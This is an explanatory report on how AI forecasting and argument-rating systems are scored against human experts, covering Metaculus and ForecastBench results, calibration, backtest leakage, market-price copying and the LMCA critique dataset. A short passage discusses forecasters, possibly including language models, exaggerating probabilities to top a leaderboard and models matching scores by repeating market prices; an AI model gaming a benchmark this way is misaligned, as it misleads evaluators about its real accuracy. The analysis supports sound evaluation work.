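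Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. A bot's luck on the questions used for selection does not make it more likely to be lucky on the questions that both bots and Pros answered, so the large number of entrants gives the bots little unfair advantage.

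A head-to-head score compares the two teams on each question. It is based on the logarithmic score, and for a yes-or-no question it is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are those the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. The bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13 if it happens and 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = +41 if it doesn't. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better. For numeric questions, the score compares how much probability each team placed near the true value.

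| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given (p = 0.935) |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the intervals up to Spring 2026. The Summer figure is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The bots showed no clear improvement for four seasons, then nearly caught up with the Pros between mid-2025 and early 2026. On yes-or-no questions alone, their score rose from −14.8 in Q2 2025 to −2.51 in Spring 2026. In relative terms and on a geometric average, they therefore gave the actual outcome about 14% less probability than the Pros did in Q2 2025, and about 2.5% less in Spring 2026.

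The further change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The Summer average of −0.26 has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly six points either way, wider than the one for Spring. The Summer data are therefore consistent with a five-point lead for either the Pros or the bots.

Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in Summer four did. Metaculus treats such rankings with caution because luck can easily change one person's rank. Combining bots helps only if they are good. In Summer, the team of ten bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

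Good Judgment's July reply cited Metaculus's earlier statement that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin". That statement was too strong for Q4 2024, when the interval for the Pros' lead included zero. It has also been out of date since September, when Wilson published the Spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). Good Judgment's point that Metaculus's questions are all short-term is still correct.

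Results from Metaculus's open tournaments are harder to interpret, because human participants can choose how many questions to answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, out of 1,130 participants in total or 54 if only those who answered most of the questions are counted. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) says that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup that August, but compares these placings to exhibition results. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

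ForecastBench compares AI systems with human forecasts from 2024 on different questions. FutureEval uses fresh human forecasts but has only about a hundred shared questions a season. Both found that the best AI systems were close to expert accuracy in mid-2026. Because the two benchmarks have different weaknesses, a flaw in either design is less likely to explain the result.

### What equal accuracy leaves open about calibration

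Two forecasters can have the same score when one is overconfident and the other underconfident. Suppose that on many questions the bots forecast 70%, the Pros forecast 80%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The bots' probabilities are five points too low and the Pros' are five points too high, but the average head-to-head score is almost zero because the Pros win three-quarters of the questions by a small margin and lose the rest by a larger one.

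The Spring 2026 results were similar. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros may therefore have been somewhat more confident than the bots, but we can't tell from the scores which team was better calibrated.

Individual successes can't settle this either. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. The cut happened, so the superforecasters got a perfect score. But if the chance of a cut had been 93%, a forecast of 100% would still have got a perfect score 93% of the time.

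The published results for the leading systems in both tests are overall scores. The institute's posts from October 2025, March 2026 and July 2026 contain no calibration curve or reliability term for the AI systems or the superforecasters. Metaculus's account of Spring 2026 has none either, and its main findings for Summer 2026 are also overall scores. These results therefore don't show whether AI systems are better or worse calibrated than human experts. A Brier score can't be lower than its reliability term, so an overall score puts only a loose limit on miscalibration. For example, the superforecasters' raw score of 0.0830 on market questions would allow a root-mean-square calibration gap of up to 29 percentage points.

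Such figures may be lacking partly because the standard methods do not suit tournaments. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that the usual ways to split a Brier score assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. In tournaments, topics and time horizons vary, and forecasters may update their forecasts. But the institute publishes its forecast files, and Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts from them, so anyone could draw separate reliability diagrams for the market and dataset questions in the ForecastBench entries.

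Calibration figures would also describe the whole system, not just its language model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration and keep it between a minimum and a maximum.

Bosse and colleagues report calibration separately. They used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and to resolve them in January 2026. The questions were mostly about politics, regulation, economics and court cases. Agents searched the web in late October, and each model then gave probabilities based on the saved research. Gemini 3 Pro came out later and used the research GPT-5 had gathered, so its forecasts were not strictly live. In the table, the gap is the square root of the reliability term.

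| Model | Brier score | Reliability (lower is better) | Gap | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 11 points | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 13 points | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 12 points | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 15 points | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.054 |

With this many questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a reliability term of only about 0.001 by chance, so all five models were clearly miscalibrated. But most of the difference between their Brier scores comes from discrimination. Gemini 3 Pro's score is 0.045 lower (better) than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and about 0.031 of that comes from higher resolution. Perfect recalibration would lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to about 0.153, which is still worse than Gemini 3 Pro's uncorrected score. GPT-5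 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but less accurate.

The models were miscalibrated partly because they leaned towards "yes". Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. This lean accounts for at least a fifth of each model's reliability term. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months almost always resolved "no". A model that takes such announcements at face value would lean towards "yes". In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus warns against this mistake by saying that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

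Researching a question more thoroughly may also improve a model's calibration. For a random 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues had agents break each question into three to five smaller ones, research and forecast those, and pass the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The reliability term fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while resolution got slightly worse, so the whole gain came from calibration. But some of the gain may be luck, because without the smaller questions the model's reliability term was twice as high on these 500 questions as on the full set. The extra research also took place two days later.

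*LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes Prophet Arena, a live test that scores models against prediction markets and reports the expected calibration error (ECE) separately. All the models selected for the paper had a lower ECE than the market, and the leading commercial models had Brier scores similar to the market's. But even GPT-5, which had the best simulated returns from betting on its forecasts, lost money. A bettor profits only by spotting individual events that the market has mispriced, and a model can be well calibrated without being able to do that.

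Models did worse in Nel's Kalshi test, which used questions that had resolved before the test but after the models' training data ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that the test showed systematic overconfidence, with most models scoring worse than the base rate. These models are older than the systems that reached parity in July 2026, and they answered directly, without the research and adjustment steps that the best bots use. De Neufville still lists overconfidence among the flaws of the newer forecasting agents, but gives no measurements.

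## What makes a forecasting score misleading?

A forecaster can get a good score because it had information about the outcomes, copied somebody else's forecasts, got lucky, or had easier questions than its rivals. Information about the outcomes, known as leakage, is mainly a problem in backtests. In a backtest, researchers pick a past date, limit a model to what people knew by then, and ask it about events that have resolved since.

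Researchers run backtests because live questions take weeks or months to resolve. A developer testing whether a new search tool improves a model's forecasts can score them immediately in a backtest. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, could test a version of a forecasting system five times on each of 400 past questions in one to three hours, for about $230.

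### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can reveal answers if it includes every question that has resolved so far. If a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 has already resolved, the answer must be yes, because nobody can know that it is no until 2036. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes.

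At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another were of this kind. Suppose a model would normally get a Brier score of 0.2 on such questions, but works out the answers from the fact that they have resolved. Its average score would improve by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. The second improvement is as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025. Paleka and colleagues do not show that any model made this deduction.

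Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless one had been found. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such dataset and gave it no search results. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same method was right only 55% and 59% of the time.

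Researchers can fix the first flaw by keeping only questions that they could have resolved by now, whatever the answer. This excludes long-range questions whose deadlines have not passed. Questions written from the news are harder to fix. Some researchers add altered versions that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues found that these were still too specific to be realistic.

### Search results from after the cutoff

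Forecasting systems usually search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after its cutoff date. Many researchers rely on the search engine's date filter to do this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with roughly 90 to 100 pages per question. A language model checked the pages for information from after the cutoff date.

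| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since they were first published. A missile database from 2017, for instance, listed launches up to 2023. Others had old text beside new links, such as a 2016 article with a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. A page can also leak an outcome by leaving something out. A model can infer that there was no US–Iran war by 2024 from a timeline of the conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war.

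El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that contained major leaks. Clean pages barely improved the score, so almost all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. An ordinary backtest would probably exaggerate accuracy less, because it would include questions without leaks and would mix leaking pages with many clean ones.

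A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when the pages are correctly dated. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found articles about US politics near the top. Few people connected that date with US politics until a crowd stormed the Capitol in 2021.

The usual remedy is to have a second language model read each search result and discard any that contain later information. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 results that had passed such a filter and found leaks in 137, or 1.37%. At this rate, a forecaster that reads fifty results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak, assuming that leaks occur independently.

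Murphy used four safeguards against leaks: a date filter, a second model, data tools that stop at the cutoff, and a block on web pages likely to contain the answer. Only 21 (1.5%) of the 1,375 results that reached the system contained leaks, but the filter also removed 577 clean results, 30% of all the clean ones. A strict filter can therefore make a model look worse than it is by removing evidence it could legitimately have used.

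El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web instead, though they did not test this. This approach works only if somebody saved the right pages in time. The ranking problem remains unless the search method is also old or very simple, and such a method may find worse evidence.

### Training cutoffs that are not firm

A forecasting score can also mislead if the model's training data included the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data are supposed to end, to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the data contain nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. It answered that it had no information about a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November.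 The press had discussed a November visit in October, so the model could have guessed the day rather than learned it from later data.

The safe remedy is to test a model only on events that happen after its release, since its training data can't contain them. But developers replace models quickly, so few questions, mostly short-term ones, will resolve while a model is still of interest.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions. All the models had better Brier scores on events from before their cutoffs than on events from after them, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Among models trained to reason at length, nearly 99% of the written reasoning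 didn't mention later events, yet the remaining gap was larger than for other models (0.097 against 0.067).

The later events might have been harder to forecast. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two had similar scores on later questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. However, DeepSeek-V3.2's training data may also have included more recent background information, which would help even if it didn't include the outcomes.

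Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this recency effect can look just like leakage. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Relative to human forecasts, four of the five did clearly better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points. A researcher who saw a model do better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones might conclude that it had memorised outcomes. Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers cannot separate leakage from recency using a model's scores alone, however many questions the test contains.

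A little leakage can improve a score a lot. Suppose that without leakage a model would give 60% to an event that later happens, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 80% and the score falls to 0.04. This drop is 75% of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would give. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its squared error.

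Zhang and Stadie measure leakage by looking for a sudden change at a model's cutoff, assuming that background knowledge fades gradually but memory of outcomes stops there. They found such a change for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over older models' live forecasts fell by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff. In their comparisons across model families, no model showed a significant drop at its own cutoff, but these tests could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, and much less leakage than that would be enough to change a ranking.

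### Forecasting whether cancer trials will finish

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, looked for leakage in forecasts of whether Phase 3 cancer trials would finish or stop early. Phase 3 trials are the large trials that usually come before approval. The main test used 675 trials from a public registry, 75% of which finished. Four language models read each trial's design without its title or registry number.

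One of the design fields, the number of patients, revealed outcomes because the registry replaces the planned number with the number actually enrolled when a trial stops early. The median number listed was 96 for stopped trials and 296 for finished ones. Ranking the trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment gave an AUROC of 0.755, while planned enrolment alone did no better than chance (0.455).

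The models could also identify many of the trials. When given a trial's design without its enrolment figure, they returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of trials, a rate they could hardly have reached by guessing.

Withholding enrolment lowered the models' AUROCs only slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.90. On 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's cutoff, the AUROCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.72. This drop may be partly because the models could not recall these outcomes from training, but the newer trials may also have been harder to predict.

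Fezzi tested the role of memory by comparing models with different training cutoffs. If Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-5.5 because it had seen more outcomes in training, its lead should have been largest on trials that ended between the two cutoffs. Instead, the lead was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on later trials, whose outcomes neither model could have seen. This is only weak evidence against memory as the cause of the lead, because just nine of the later trials had stopped.

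Fezzi also measured calibration on the 675 trials. The baseline gives every trial an 84.2% chance of finishing, the completion rate among older trials, and has a Brier score of 0.193.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Brier score after rescaling | Brier score without enrolment (not rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 0.142 |
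| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Base rate | 0.193 | 0.087 | – | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.219 | 0.148 | 0.258 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Each of these answers has a squared error of either 0 or 1, so even a moderate share of wrong answers produces a poor Brier score. The model's AUROC was 0.767, so it still separated trials with different outcomes reasonably well. Rescaling its probabilities with a rule fitted on other trials lowered its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148, well below the baseline.

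All four models underestimated the chance that trials would finish, giving averages of 66% to 71%. These figures don't show how well calibrated the models would be on new trials, because the models may have remembered the trials used here. All columns except the last also include the enrolment field, which leaks the outcome.

### Copying human forecasts

Many test questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where a model with a search tool may find the current human forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that it is then circular to claim the model matches human forecasters, since it can match the market by repeating its price. ForecastBench puts a recent price in the prompt, so it is clear that the model had access to one.

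Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price unchanged on ForecastBench's market questions would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index in August 2026, where higher is better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, so nearly all of the models' apparent skill came from the price, and they would have done better by copying it.

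The test in which 442 of 527 entries did reliably worse than the market used the market price from the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that entrants saw in the prompt. The price on the due date was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so an entry that copied the price in the prompt exactly would usually score slightly worse than the market. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than copying. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no better than an entry that copied the price in the prompt.

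A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. One highly ranked entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, but it may have reached some of them independently. Most sensible forecasters would also agree on the many questions that were already nearly settled, and the superforecasters saw the market prices too.

Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the human forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it. In Murphy's backtest, the market price alone had a Brier Index of 81.5. Murphy's system did worse without the price (77.1) but better with it (84.2), so it had useful information that the price did not include. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *AIA Forecaster*, on 1,610 questions from busy markets. Their system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was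 more accurate than the market alone.

Showing a model the market price may reduce how much its forecast adds to the market's. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combined forecasts from four models with outside forecasts on 4,974 questions. The gain from combining them was 0.00153 when the models had not seen the outside forecast and 0.00072 when they had. Both gains are tiny, but the result suggests that a user who plans to average a model's forecast with the market's should get the model's forecast before showing it the price, if they show it at all.

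### Betting on linked questions

Suppose one coin flip decides ten questions. If the coin lands heads, all ten events happen, and if it lands tails, none do. An honest forecaster gives each event a 50% chance, while a gambler bets on heads and gives each a 95% chance.

| Forecast for all ten | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.4525 |

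Reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected Brier score, but not the best chance of ranking first. The gambler does much worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a second gambler bets on tails, one of the two gamblers will always beat the honest forecaster.

Against a single honest rival, a gambler could win as often by saying 51% as by making a more extreme forecast, and the expected score would be only 0.0001 worse than an honest forecaster's. More extreme forecasts help only against other gamblers, so entrants have a stronger incentive to exaggerate on a crowded leaderboard than in a contest between two forecasters.

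In real tests, a major event can have the same effect as the coin. Someone forecasting 2025 politics in September 2024 could have assumed a winner of the presidential election and based every other forecast on that. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted trying to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models do this, but the table can mislead even if no model is gambling on purpose. If developers test many models with different biases, the top model will often be one whose bias happened to suit that year's events, and its score will probably be worse the next year.

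Linked questions also contain less information than their number suggests. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent questions is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of questions, m is the number in each linked group and ρ is the correlation within a group. The ten coin questions have a correlation of 1, so they count as 10/(1 + 9) = 1 question. With a correlation of 0.5 they would count as 1.8. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has groups of about 45 very similar questions. Its whole question set is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, roughly a fortieth of the actual number.

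Links between questions can also make a good forecaster look miscalibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hundred questions, each asking whether a different one of a hundred cardinals will become pope. Giving each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them wins. A better-informed forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each, and one of the favourites wins. This forecaster looks underconfident, because events given 10% happened 20% of the time. But with only one winner, the observed frequency among the five favourites had to be either 0% or 20%. The better-informed forecaster still has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

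Paleka and colleagues recommend running several backtests with different starting dates, so that a single election or pandemic affects only one of them. A forecaster that gambled would then have to be lucky in several backtests to score well. This requires more questions and a longer period, and both are scarce for models with recent training cutoffs.

### Question difficulty and small samples

Murphy tested twelve versions of a forecasting system, each of which forecast the same 400 questions five times. Differences between questions explained 62.2% of the variance in scores, and differences between versions only 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% was mostly variation between repeated runs, plus any tendency for particular versions to suit particular questions. Differences between forecasters would probably explain more of the variance in a more varied group, since most of the twelve versions were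 modifications of one system.

Differences in question difficulty can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.04 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones, while B scores 0.06 and 0.24. Lower scores are better, so A is better on both kinds. But if A answers 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, and B answers 80 easy and 20 hard, A averages 0.184 and B averages 0.096.

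In a paired comparison, both forecasters answer the same questions, and the analyst averages the differences between their scores. This removes the advantage of easier questions and much of the random variation. Suppose each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, and A leads B by an average of 0.03. If they each answer a different set of a hundred questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.028, so the lead could easily be chance. If they answer the same hundred and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.013, less than half the lead. To get the same precision from different sets, each forecaster would need to answer five hundred questions.

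A very small test gives imprecise results even with pairing. On 113 Metaculus questions, the 95% interval for the Brier score of Murphy's system ran from 0.10 to 0.18, a range that includes scores typical of both excellent and mediocre forecasters. Pairing also doesn't make linked questions independent, so an analyst should treat each linked group as a unit when calculating the standard error.

Finding enough shared questions can also be hard. In a backtest, the questions must date from after the latest cutoff among the models compared, so adding one new model can rule out most of the questions that could fairly test the older models. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment avoids the need for shared questions, but the result then depends on how good the adjustment is.

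## How are ratings of arguments checked against experts?

Researchers can check a model's rating of an argument only against ratings by experts on the subject, because no event settles whether an argument is good.

Checking ratings of arguments against experts is worth doing only if experts agree about arguments more than they agree about conclusions. Cooper and colleagues think they do, especially when they see an argument in its context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare, and Bob objects that the theory breaks down when the amount of welfare is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is sensible if Alice has not dealt with infinite cases, and nearly irrelevant if she has said that her theory covers only finite ones.

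Some evidence suggests that experts can agree on an argument's strength while disagreeing about its conclusion. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often accept that the same arguments are important. When several experts rated and discussed the same critiques, they largely agreed on how strong one critique was, though they disagreed about its conclusion. But raters can't always avoid judging a conclusion. If a position depends on the existence of God and a critique denies that God exists, anyone who rates the critique has to take a side on that question.

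### The LMCA dataset

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each entry pairs a position text with a critique of it, on topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The positions come mainly from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and language models. Models also wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version.

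The team chose some of these critiques because they were hard for models to judge. It had models write many critiques, asked its best model judges to rate them, and picked some that the judges disagreed on and some that they rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Models may therefore make larger errors on LMCA than on an ordinary collection of arguments.

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

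- Centrality: how much damage it would do to the position if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: how precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing to the critique.
- Single issue: whether the critique sticks to one point.
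- Overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

The rubric ties centrality to a reader's beliefs. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, so there is a 75% chance that at least one is true. If X turned out to be false, the 75% would fall to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far a critique refutes the whole position. To set the overall rating, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation in confused, error-filled text might get 0.5 instead of 1.

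Raters often split the credit for a critique differently between centrality and strength. For example, one position in the dataset is in favour of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and one critique of it is that voters would still have to think strategically. One expert gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.34 for the first expert and 0.32 for the second, and both gave an overall rating of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare a model's product with the experts' and ignore the separate scores.

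The rubric also has rules for cases where raters might otherwise use the scale differently. "Most philosophers reject this view" gets no credit for strength, because it appeals to authority. Adding a bad argument to a good critique lowers the critique's correctness score but usually not its strength score. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the critique gets a very low score.

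A model without these rules may rate arguments too high or too low even if it interprets them correctly. In the main ranking test of 2025, the models received only the guidance for the overall rating, which may explain some of their errors.

### How the experts made their ratings

The experts did not see who had written a critique, although they could often tell when a model had written it. Rating a short position and critique took them about 5 to 15 minutes. When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating, but the team also kept the originals.

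The main rater, Emery Cooper, also rechecked the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This probably corrected some mistakes. But it could also make those models look slightly better than they are, because nobody looked as hard for mistakes where she and the models agreed.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 release, so at most 679 critiques have more than one rating. For more than half of the critiques, the reference label is therefore one person's opinion, almost always the main rater's.

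### A critique that misled a model

Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique an overall rating of 0.9, while the experts rated it 0.05 or lower. The critique is that the argument's first premise, about what Aunt Dahlia believes, already contains an "ought".

Claude Opus 4 rated the critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The critique fails because the premise describes a belief. The model's written reasoning included this point, but its conclusion was still that the premise "smuggles in normative content".

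Another critique of the same argument attacks the second premise instead, on the grounds that anyone who says all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, is already making a moral claim. The same three experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.00. The two critiques open with the same sentence and reach the same conclusion, so a judge has to follow the reasoning to tell them apart.

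Cooper and colleagues call the error fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Including a few rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

### Two ways to score a judge

Cooper and colleagues score judges in two ways. The first, the weighted pairwise ranking error, checks whether the judge puts each pair of critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. The penalty is zero for a correct order, the difference between the expert's two overall ratings for a wrong order, and half that difference for a tie. If the expert gave 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty for reversing them is only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. The penalties are averaged over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

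The second score is a weighted absolute error. For each dimension, it takes the gap between the judge's rating and the expert's, ignoring the sign:

error = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead weight gap + 0.05 × single issue gap

If the expert rated a critique below 0.5 for clarity, the error is the average of the overall gap and the clarity gap. The other ratings mean little when the expert can't understand the critique.

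Claude Opus 4's ratings of the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique differed from the main rater's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 for centrality times strength and 1.0 for correctness. The weighted error is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, about three times the model's average error of 0.242.

The better judge on one score can be the worse judge on the other. Suppose experts give three critiques of a position overall ratings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and two judges rate the same critiques. For simplicity, the mean error here uses only the overall ratings.

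| | Weak critique | Middling critique | Strong critique | Ranking error | Mean error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Judge A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Judge B | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.80 |

Judge A puts the critiques in the right order but rates the weak one far too high. Judge B is within 0.05 on two critiques but rates the strong one below the middling one. The penalty for that mistake is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, or 0.133 averaged over the three pairs.

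Judge A is better for finding the single best critique, but Judge B is better for discarding critiques rated below 0.5, because Judge A rates none of the three below 0.5. Judge A's fault is easier to correct. Converting each judge's ratings with a least-squares line would lower Judge A's mean error to about 0.07 but leave Judge B's at about 0.17.

### Why ranking and correlation hide miscalibration

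The ranking error depends only on the order of the judge's ratings. Judge A would still have a ranking error of zero if it halved all its ratings or squared them. The ranking error also compares critiques only within a position, so it can't show whether a judge rates critiques too high in ethics and too low in politics.

Correlation also depends on the spacing between ratings, and across a whole dataset it would usually fall if a judge were generous on some topics and strict on others. But it doesn't change if all the ratings are shifted or stretched uniformly. Judge A's ratings have a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' ratings, even though Judge A rates 0.25 too high on average. Such errors matter when people use the ratings themselves, for example to test whether a model can write a very strong critique, as Cooper and colleagues suggest.

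Absolute error does depend on the level of the ratings, but it can penalise a calibrated judge. Suppose experts rate every critique either 0 or 1, and a judge predicts the right rating 80% of the time. The judge is calibrated if it gives 0.8 instead of 1 and 0.2 instead of 0, because the critiques it rates 0.8 then have an average expert rating of 0.8. This lowers its mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.16 but raises its mean absolute error from 0.20 to 0.32.

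Cooper and colleagues give a similar example. They treat the reward for cautious ratings as a drawback of squared error because they care mostly about how models order critiques, but it is an advantage for anyone who wants calibrated ratings. An analyst could also check calibration directly with an adapted reliability diagram, which would group the critiques by the judge's rating and plot the experts' average rating for each group.

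### Results on LMCA

The 2025 paper gives both scores for a range of models, all of them now old. Lower is better for both.

| Judge | Ranking error | Weighted absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |

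A judge that rates at random gets half of the pairs wrong on average, so its ranking error is half the average difference between the expert's ratings. GPT-5's error is a little under half of the random judge's, which means it got about 23% of the pairs wrong when each pair is weighted by the difference between the expert's ratings.

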